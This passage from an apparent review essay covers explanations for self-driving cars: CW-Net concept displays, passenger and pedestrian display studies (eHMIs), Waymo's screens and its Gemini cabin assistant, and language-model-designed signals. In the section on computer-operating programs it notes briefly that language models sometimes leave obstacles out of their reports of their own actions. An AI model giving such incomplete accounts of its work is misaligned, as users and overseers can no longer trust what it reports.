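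In another case, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner had responded to them. CW-Net's output indicated that it had not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because a separate emergency braking system took over. After noticing the problem on the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and later analysis showed that this caution was justified.

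Tomov writes that the car was properly detecting the cyclist, while MIT AeroAstro reports that the model was not properly configured to do so. Both accounts could be right if another part of the software detected the cyclist but the planner did not use the detection.

This is the best argument for CW-Net in the road tests, because the display was useful for what it left out. A language model describing the scene would almost certainly have cited the cyclist, as would a driver watching the car stop, and both would have been wrong about the planner. However, CW-Net covers only the planner, and the emergency system did the braking, so a passenger who asked why the car stopped would have needed an explanation from that system.

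The causal guarantee does not apply to the third case, which involved parked vehicles. There, Kenny and colleagues ran the concept classifier in parallel with the planner, so it labeled concepts after the fact and did not affect the choice of path. Tomov's statement that the explanations "aren't just educated guesses generated after the fact" is therefore too broad. The parallel version is more like the decision tree in the rescue game, though it has the advantage of using the planner's own internal numbers.

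All three cases come from an experienced safety driver, and no comparable driver faced the same situations without the display. The cases show that the explanations can correct a driver's wrong idea in a real car, but not how often they do, or how often the classifier's false reports give a driver a new wrong idea.

### The online test with non-experts

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people, this time with a comparison. They measured how strongly participants agreed with a wrong mental model of the car, such as the belief that it stops because of the cone. Average agreement was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them.

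That is a large difference, but people can reject a wrong idea about the car more easily than they can form a right one. Someone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" has good reason to doubt that the cone is responsible, but may still be unable to say where the car will stop next. Predicting the car's behaviour is a stricter test, and according to MIT AeroAstro, people in online studies based on real driving in Las Vegas did that significantly better with CW-Net's explanations too.

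The study did not test words alone. The phrases and percentages appeared beside a map of detected objects, so participants could compare the phrases with the map. The phrase "approaching stopped vehicle" is much more informative beside a map that shows no vehicle. A passenger who only heard the phrase might only have looked for the vehicle. The display also used fixed phrases rather than sentences from a language model, so the results are not evidence for or against fluent text.

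### What passengers made of highlighting on real roads

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested highlighting with passengers in real vehicles on the road, using mixed reality to add graphics to the view. A "perception" display marked objects such as buses, bicycles and pedestrians, and an "attention" display showed a heat map of hazardous areas. The researchers tested each display alone and both together, shown either all the time or only when there was a risk, which made six versions. According to a summary by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, there were seven conditions, so the seventh was probably a ride without explanations.

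Marking what the car had detected improved passengers' ratings of usability, trust, safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though the markings gave no reason for the car's actions. Continuous marking reduced anxiety. The combined display also increased confidence in the car's decisions when it appeared only occasionally, which suggests that occasional use of the heat map was helpful.

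The displays simulated what a self-driving car might perceive and attend to. The heat map came from a network trained on recordings of crashes, so it marked places where an accident seemed likely and was not a saliency map of the policy driving the car. The results therefore show whether passengers find such highlighting helpful, not whether it faithfully represents how the car makes decisions. Higher trust is also good only if the car deserves it. To test whether the trust was deserved, the researchers would have needed a car that detected things badly on some rides, as Omeiza and colleagues had in virtual reality.

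The study did not include explanations in words, although the researchers say their method would work for those too. It gives some support to showing a picture without giving a reason, at least for a passenger who mainly wants to know that the car has noticed the cyclist.

In *TimelyTale*, the same group (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) then had passengers ride on real roads in a car they believed was driving itself, and note when they wanted an explanation and what it should contain. Sensors recorded the road, the car's movements and the passenger's body, including posture and facial temperature. The dataset covers 15.2 hours.

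The car's movements and the passengers' physical responses predicted these requests best. This may help explain why Shen and colleagues, who used video clips, had so little success predicting the need for an explanation from the scene, since a person watching a clip does not feel the jolt. If the finding holds up, a robotaxi could use hard braking as a cue to give an explanation, which is much simpler than interpreting the whole street.

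A hidden driver has to drive the same way for every participant, and the participants have to believe that the car is driving itself. *TimelyTale* cites an experiment by Pai and colleagues that compared a hidden driver with real automation and found no significant difference in people's perceptions or behaviour. This is reassuring, though a small experiment can easily miss a difference. Passengers may also be calmer with an experimenter present than they would be alone.

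### A display tested against no display

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, gave 36 people a ride of about eight minutes in a shuttle that really drove itself, in real traffic in a German 30 km/h zone. Half of them had a screen that visualised the driving data, and the other half rode without one as a comparison group. A safety operator was on board, as German law requires.

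Passengers with the screen gave significantly higher ratings for ease of use, enjoyment and sense of control. The effect size for such a comparison is

r = |Z| / √N,

where Z is the test statistic and N is the number of people. For ease of use and enjoyment this gives 3.040 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.51, and for control 3.302 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.55. Both are above 0.5, the usual threshold for a strong effect. The questionnaire had about ten scales, so one false positive would be unsurprising, but chance would rarely produce three results this strong.

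The other scales, including trust, perceived safety and transparency, showed no significant differences. Schneider and colleagues still conclude that the screen improved understanding of the shuttle's actions. The ratings give little support for this, since transparency is the scale closest to understanding. Nobody tested whether passengers could predict what the shuttle would do. A safer conclusion is that the screen made the ride more pleasant and made passengers feel more in control, although they had no more control than the other passengers.

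The ride was also short. Suppose a puzzling stop happens once in 50 rides. In a group of 18 passengers, the chance that at least one experiences such a stop is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%. The chance that it happens in both groups, so that their reactions can be compared, is only about 9%. A study of this size can measure how people feel about an ordinary ride, but it can rarely compare their reactions to the moments when an explanation matters most.

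### What a robotaxi's screen shows

Waymo, an American company that runs a driverless taxi service, has shown passengers both pictures and words since the service's early days. A few months after the service opened in Arizona, Ryan Powell, who led Waymo's design team, described the passenger screen in Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*.

The screen showed the planned path as a green line, nearby vehicles as flat blue rectangles, and pedestrians and cyclists as moving figures made of points from the car's laser sensor. Riders liked seeing arms and legs move. The designers had also tried drawing vehicles from laser points, but the laser reaches only the side facing the car, so the vehicles looked half finished. They worried that riders would think the car's perception was faulty, so they switched to rectangles.

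This correction was reasonable because the half-drawn vehicles would have misled riders about how well the car could detect traffic. But it also shows that the designers chose the picture to reassure riders, whereas an engineer looking for faults would want the raw points.

The lower part of the screen showed short messages, including "exactly why the car has stopped" and notices that the car was waiting for pedestrians to clear. The car used sound only in a few situations, such as when it braked suddenly for something the passenger could not see, and always with a message on the screen. Riders with impaired vision could turn on extra spoken information, for instance about the junction the car was crossing.

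In the invented street, such a screen would mark all three pedestrians the same way, so the passenger still could not tell which one the message referred to. Powell gives no evidence on whether the messages matched the driving software's decisions or helped riders understand the car better.

The green line has some outside support. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites research by Colley and colleagues in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing other road users' predicted paths increased mental load.

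Waymo began offering its newest vehicle, the Ojai, to selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). The Ojai has a different layout, with three screens that show different content depending on where people sit, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). One rider may have the full controls while the other screens show a simple trip status or a music player. A setting called Calm Mode dims the rider's screen and leaves very little trip information on it.

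Waymo's announcement of Calm Mode covers ride information, music and cabin controls. It doesn't mention messages about why the car has stopped, so Waymo may have kept them. If explanations return when the car does something unexpected, Calm Mode fits the evidence that most people don't want ordinary driving explained.

### Voice assistants without access to the driving

The Ojai also has a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini, but it cannot tell a passenger why the car has stopped. Waymo states that the assistant "does not have access to real-time driving data" and works independently of the Waymo Driver, its driving system. A rider can ask it to have the car pull over, but it has no other control over speed or route. It can also adjust the temperature, give journey information and answer general questions.

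In *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*, published before the launch, Wong describes finding more than 1,200 lines of an earlier version of the assistant's instructions in the code of Waymo's app. The assistant had to keep its identity separate from the driving system. If a rider asked how it saw the road, it had to say that "the Waymo Driver" used cameras and other sensors, not that "I" did. It was not allowed to invent an answer when it lacked the data. Dataconomy's *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant* (2025) reports that the assistant was also told not to explain or comment on the car's driving actions in real time. In that version, riders still had to press a button to make the car pull over, so Waymo has since changed at least some of the rules.

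These restrictions stop the assistant from inventing a plausible reason, such as the woman at the kerb. But they also stop it from usefully answering "why did you just do that?", the user function at level 3 of the draft IEEE standard, even though asking the assistant is the most natural way to find out. The passenger has to rely on the screen or press the button for Rider Support, which is available at any time according to Waymo's *In-car features*.

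In *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) argues that cabin assistants in general mislead people by appearing to be the driving system. Carmakers such as NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already offer animated characters, mostly for entertainment and information, and Hardin expects them to start answering questions about driving. Passengers might rely on what such a character tells them about the car, and feel betrayed when they learn that it was only observing the driving system from outside.

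Hardin's claim that occupants are not told about this separation is too sweeping, given how firmly Waymo required it in its instructions. Riders may not notice the difference between "I" and "the Waymo Driver", however. In an experiment that Hardin cites, trust was no different when a car had separate voice agents for driving and entertainment than when it had a single agent, so careful wording may not be enough to convey the separation.

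The obvious remedy is to connect the assistant to the driving system. With a one-way connection from the planner, the assistant could turn something like CW-Net's concept estimates into a sentence and answer follow-up questions about them. Hardin has found no demonstration of an animated assistant that does this. If information also flows back to the planner, a passenger who complains about slow driving might cause the car to take more risks. A one-way connection avoids this, although the language model could still describe the estimates wrongly.

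### Programs that operate a computer

A program that books a ticket or fills in a form for someone can explain itself more easily. It typically works from images of the screen, chooses a click or some typing, and checks the result. Its user may see a plan before it starts, a running narration while it works, and screenshots marked where it clicked.

Suppose a user asks for a train on Friday the 12th and the program selects the 13th. The plan ("find a train, choose a fare, pay") is correct, and the narration ("selecting the travel date") is true but doesn't reveal the error. A screenshot with "13" outlined shows the error to anyone who looks at it and remembers the request.

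The outline is more trustworthy here than in a car, because the software can draw it from the recorded position of the click. An outline around a pedestrian is meant to show why the car acted, which is much harder to establish than what a program did. For the same reason, a template that fills in the selected date ("selected Saturday the 13th") may be safer than a sentence the language model writes freely, particularly since such models sometimes leave obstacles out of their reports.

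People can miss an error even when it is visible. A task might take 40 steps, and few users will compare 40 screenshots with their request. A single summary just before payment, when a mistake becomes expensive, takes less attention to check. It would show the date, the price and the screenshot they came from. To test such a display, researchers would have to plant wrong dates and prices and count how many users miss, since users who miss an error have no reason to rate the explanation badly.

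### What changes when nobody has a comparison group

Companies have far more field data than researchers, but riders' behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to explanations. Suppose a robotaxi company starts displaying a reason for every unexpected stop, and calls to its support line fall from 40 to 30 per 1,000 such stops. Over the same months, riders get used to the car and a software update makes the stops gentler. If calls also fall from 40 to 32 in cars without the messages, the messages account for only 2 of the 10-call drop.

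Surveys of regular riders also miss people who disliked the service and stopped using it. If 1,000 riders rate their anxiety from 1 to 7, and 800 answer 2 while 200 answer 6, the average is 2.8. If the anxious 200 then stop riding, the average in the next survey falls to 2.0, although nobody has become calmer. A company that introduced explanations between the two surveys could easily attribute the drop to the explanations.

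A robotaxi company is well placed to avoid both errors because it can show the messages only to randomly chosen riders and keep counting riders who leave. If a puzzling stop happens once in 50 rides, 10,000 rides in each group would include about 200 such stops. The company could then compare how often riders in each group called support, asked the car to pull over or stopped booking.

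## Studies of pedestrians and other bystanders

A passenger who misses a message can read it again or call the support line, but a bystander usually has no screen and very little time. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) cites research in which some pedestrians began looking at the windscreen when the vehicle was about 25 metres away. At 50 km/h, a car covers that distance in

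25 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 1.8 seconds,

and at 30 km/h in 3 seconds. That is long enough to find out whether the car will stop, but hardly long enough to learn why. Researchers have therefore mostly tested messages about what the vehicle will do, which the draft IEEE standard does not clearly require.

### What a vehicle can display

Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent filed in 2013, describes a car that detects a pedestrian about to cross, works out how to respond and then announces what it is doing or about to do. The car could use a physical sign, an electronic sign, lights or a loudspeaker. The patent's drawings also include a stop sign and a "do not walk" symbol on the car door, which instruct the pedestrian instead of describing the car's plans. Designers still disagree about whether it is better to instruct pedestrians or to tell them what the car will do.

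By 2018, companies had shown many other ideas. Nissan put "After you" on a windscreen, Mercedes-Benz projected a zebra crossing onto the road, Ford tried a moving bar of white light, and Jaguar Land Rover gave a vehicle eyes that looked at pedestrians. Researchers call these external human–machine interfaces, or eHMIs.

### Text against symbols and lights

De Clercq and colleagues (2019) compared four displays on simulated cars: front brake lights, a moving bar of light, a smiley and the word WALK. Some cars had no display. In virtual reality headsets, 28 people stood beside a road and held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Most cars drove past at 50 km/h, but some stopped.

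When a car was stopping, people felt safe 65% of the time without a display and 74% to 76% of the time with one. The four displays did not differ significantly over the whole experiment. The text display, WALK, worked from the first encounter, but it worked no better than the others once people had learned what those meant. When the researchers afterwards showed all 28 participants still pictures of the "stopping" signals, 27 felt safe to cross with WALK, 22 with the smiley, 18 with the brake lights and 17 with the moving bar.

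Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019), in *Survey on eHMI concepts*, reached a similar conclusion with far more people. In their first survey, 1,466 people from 72 countries rated the clarity of 28 images, videos and drawings of eHMIs from industry. Displays with text were generally the clearest, and light signals were among the least clear. For some displays, up to 8% of respondents mentioned a sensor or scanning. A projected zebra crossing scored 4.33 out of 5, close to the 4.43 for a "go ahead" display, probably because people already know the pattern.

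The clearest concept combined the words "go ahead" with an arrow and animated eyes. The video also showed a pedestrian crossing safely, which practically gave away the meaning, so the result is weaker evidence for using words and pictures together than it seems.

The second survey was better controlled. The researchers added each of 15 displays to the same photograph of an approaching car and asked 1,319 people whether they would feel safe to cross. The table shows the percentage who answered yes for some of the displays.

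| Display | Green | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALK | 85.6% | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| WILL STOP | 69.5% | 66.2% | 56.9% |
| Coloured panel without text | 24.7% | 14.7% | 19.6% |

The words mattered much more than the colour, although red weakened both messages. Respondents could not see whether the car was slowing down, so a display would probably have less influence on a street than it did in the survey. Between 17% and 20% of respondents said they would feel safe in front of a car displaying DON'T WALK or WON'T STOP. Some of them may not have understood English or may have answered carelessly.

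A later online experiment with 1,434 people included moving cars (Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues, *Supplementary data for the paper 'How should external Human-Machine Interfaces behave?'*). For cars that stopped, WALK again made people feel safer than WILL STOP, and a light bar made them feel least safe.

### When the display is wrong

A persuasive display is dangerous if it is wrong. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested this with 60 people in a simulator where they could walk across a virtual road. The researchers told participants that a pulsing band of white light meant the car was giving way. Some cars gave way without the light and others did not give way at all, so participants had a reason to keep watching the car itself.

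In the first 36 trials, the light came on 18 times and was right each time. In the 37th, it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept driving at 48 km/h and would have reached the participant in about 2.8 seconds. Thirty-five percent of participants walked onto the road. Trust then fell and perceived risk rose sharply.

Eighteen correct signals are weaker evidence of reliability than they may seem. Even if one signal in ten were wrong, a pedestrian would have a 15% chance (0.9¹⁸) of seeing 18 correct ones in a row. People can't learn from their own crossings whether a signal is safe enough to rely on, so the manufacturer has to establish this before the car goes on the road.

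*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) describes a smaller experiment in which cars showed pedestrians a green walking figure or a yellow hand. Nine of the 18 participants saw one wrong symbol in 12 trials. Their trust and feeling of safety dropped, then recovered quickly. Nobody was hit, but only about half of the nine saw the dangerous error, a walking figure on a car that didn't stop. The others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped, which at worst made them wait unnecessarily.

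This difference matters for design because a false "walk" can kill someone, while a false "wait" only delays them by a few seconds. If the car's software is unsure, the safer choice is to show nothing that invites someone to cross. But a blank display is ambiguous. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* points out that researchers have paid very little attention to how pedestrians respond when a display stays off. A pedestrian might conclude that the car will not stop, that it has no such display or that the display is broken.

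### Real streets and hidden drivers

Displays seem to have less influence outdoors. In a field experiment by Clamann and colleagues, 50 people met a vehicle that displayed either a walk/don't-walk symbol or its speed. Neither display significantly changed how long they took to decide. Although 76% said they had seen the display, only 12% said it had influenced them. Participants seem to have relied mainly on how far away the vehicle was.

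Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017), in *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*, studied cars that appeared to drive themselves but were always controlled by a human. In the version published with colleagues in 2018, 24 people believed they were meeting self-driving cars. A "self-driving" sign did not significantly change the smallest gap in which they would cross or how stressed they felt, though most noticed that the cars looked different. The sign did not indicate whether the car would stop, so the experiment shows only that this label made little difference.

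Despite these field results, a wrong display may still be harmful. Kaleefathullah and colleagues made their light so bright that nobody was likely to miss it, explained its meaning and let people see it work many times. People in a city full of robotaxis would gain the same experience, so their reliance on such displays could grow even though the first street trials found very little.

Displays probably help most when a vehicle's movement doesn't show what it will do next. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* reports that they reduce uncertainty particularly at low speed or when a vehicle's intention is unclear. For example, when a robotaxi has stopped in the middle of a block, a pedestrian can see that it is stationary but not whether it will stay there.

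### The limits of short text

Almost all of this evidence concerns messages of one or two English words. In the first survey by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, people from English-speaking countries found text clearer than people from other countries did, although text scored best in both groups. The survey was in English, so it could not include anyone who cannot read the language. Young children and adults who cannot read would also need something other than text.

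*Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, which studied road users in China, Germany and the United States, recommends basing displays in different countries on symbols, combined with sound. This conflicts less with the surveys than it appears to, because text may be clearest for people who can read it, but more people can understand a familiar symbol.

Distance is a stricter limit. A person with normal eyesight can just make out a letter that spans 5 arcminutes, or one twelfth of a degree. At 50 metres, this requires a letter height of

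50 m × tan(5/60°) ≈ 7.3 cm.

If each letter is as wide as it is high, WALK takes up about 29 cm. "Waiting for you to cross" has 24 characters including spaces and takes up about 1.75 metres, nearly the full width of a car. Someone with half the visual acuity needs letters twice as large, so the sentence would no longer fit on one line. These sizes are minimums for good conditions, and rain or glare would require larger letters. The longer message could still work for the woman beside the stationary robotaxi, only a few metres away.

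Lee, Madigan and Wang (2026) note in *Crossing in the dark*, a study of older pedestrians, that much of the research has tested young adults in daylight. Blind pedestrians need sound, but a loudspeaker that says "walk" also reaches people the car has not detected.

Text on the front of the car has the same problem, since each of the three pedestrians in the invented street could think "Waiting for you" was meant for them. An outline can show people inside the car which person a sentence refers to. A display on the outside could point towards the woman using eyes or the lit section of a light bar, though people standing close together might still disagree about where it is pointing.

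### "Walk" or "will stop"?

The surveys favour messages that tell pedestrians to walk. People tend to read a message from their own point of view, and pedestrian lights already tell them when to walk.

Volvo and the Nissan researcher Melissa Cefkin have nevertheless argued that a car should not instruct others. Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that a pedestrian who obeys a car's WALK message might step in front of traffic that the car has not detected coming from the other direction, and the manufacturer could be liable. WALK also requires the car to recognise pedestrians, whereas "will stop" describes only the car's own plan.

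The higher score for WALK also counts against it, because more pedestrians would believe the sign when it was wrong. If the survey answers carried over to the street, a wrong green WALK would persuade 856 of every 1,000 pedestrians that crossing was safe, compared with 695 for a wrong WILL STOP, putting 161 more people at risk. The case for stating the car's intention is stronger, because the car controls whether it stops but not what traffic in the next lane does.

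A designer may not have to give up much clarity. The company drive.ai displayed "Waiting for you to cross" with a picture of a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and this was among the four clearest concepts in the first survey. It describes what the car is doing and makes clear that the message is for a pedestrian. If several people are nearby, "Waiting" with the same picture avoids the ambiguous "you".

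ISO/TR 23049, a 2018 technical report on visual communication from automated vehicles to other road users, gives international guidance on these displays. ISO technical reports set no requirements, so it does not require companies to use either wording.

### Delivery robots and drones

A delivery robot at walking pace takes about seven seconds to cover ten metres, so people near it have time to read or hear a sentence. It may also need to say things that a car rarely does. *Automating eHMI Action Design with LLMs for Automated Vehicle Communication* (Xia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) includes a robot trapped behind boxes that asks for help, and a fragile robot stuck in snow that politely declines help. Giving a reason is useful here, because a bystander who knows that only the owner may repair the robot is less likely to pull it out of the snow.

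Drones are harder than cars to equip with signals for bystanders. Letters must be at least 4.4 cm high to be read from 30 metres, and the people below may be on any side. Rotor noise can drown out speech. Lights are easier to see, but the experiments with cars suggest that people would have to learn what they mean. None of those experiments involved a drone, so their results are only tentative evidence about drones.

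### Messages and signals from language models

In their 2025 study, Xia and colleagues gave language models eight fixed messages and asked them to express each one with robotic eyes, a mechanical arm, a light bar or a screen of facial expressions. The models returned lists of positions and speeds, such as the angles of the arm's joints, which the researchers turned into videos. Forty people then rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each video expressed its message.

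The best model averaged 2.73 and two human experts averaged 2.77, not a significant difference. The other three models did significantly worse than the experts. But the middle of the scale is 3, so on average raters did not agree that even the experts' signals expressed the message. The raters also already knew the message, while a passer-by would have to guess it. For "I am stuck. Could you please help me out?", a robot would do better to display or speak the sentence.

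In *See2Refine*, Xia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 20,736 messages for different vehicles, road users, directions and distances. Two researchers rated 200 of the situations and messages for validity, giving an average of 5.3 out of 7. The team then trained a smaller model to design signals for these messages. A vision-language model inferred the meaning of each design from an animation and scored it, and the team trained the smaller model to favor designs with higher scores.

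Eighteen people rated the results, half for eyes and half for light bars. Training raised the average scores by nearly 8%. The largest gains were in whether people felt the signal was meant for them, which is the most useful improvement for a street with several pedestrians. Three larger commercial models still scored higher without this training.

The trained model took about seven seconds to design a signal, and a car at 30 km/h travels 58 metres in that time. Faster hardware would shorten the delay but would not fix the 11% of the model's light-bar designs that were in an invalid format. A car would therefore need a stored signal to fall back on, and at an ordinary crossing it might as well use that one from the start.

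Another objection to having a model invent signals on the spot is that nobody can learn a pattern that changes with each encounter. People in the experiment by de Clercq and colleagues learned the light signals because each one always meant the same thing. Language models are more useful before the vehicle goes on the road, when they can propose messages and translations for people to test. In *Cross or Nah?*, Alam and Bazilinskyy (2025) had 13 models play pedestrians and score their willingness to cross in front of cars with displays. This could help discard bad ideas early, but a model looking at a picture is not at risk from an approaching car.

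Generating messages with a language model helps most when no fixed phrase exists and the bystander has time. A delivery robot blocked by a fallen bicycle could ask a passer-by to move it, switch to that person's language and answer "where should I put it?" A car facing a pedestrian at the kerb needs only two messages, one to say it is waiting and one to say it is about to move. Its planner can choose between two tested messages faster than a language model can write a new one.
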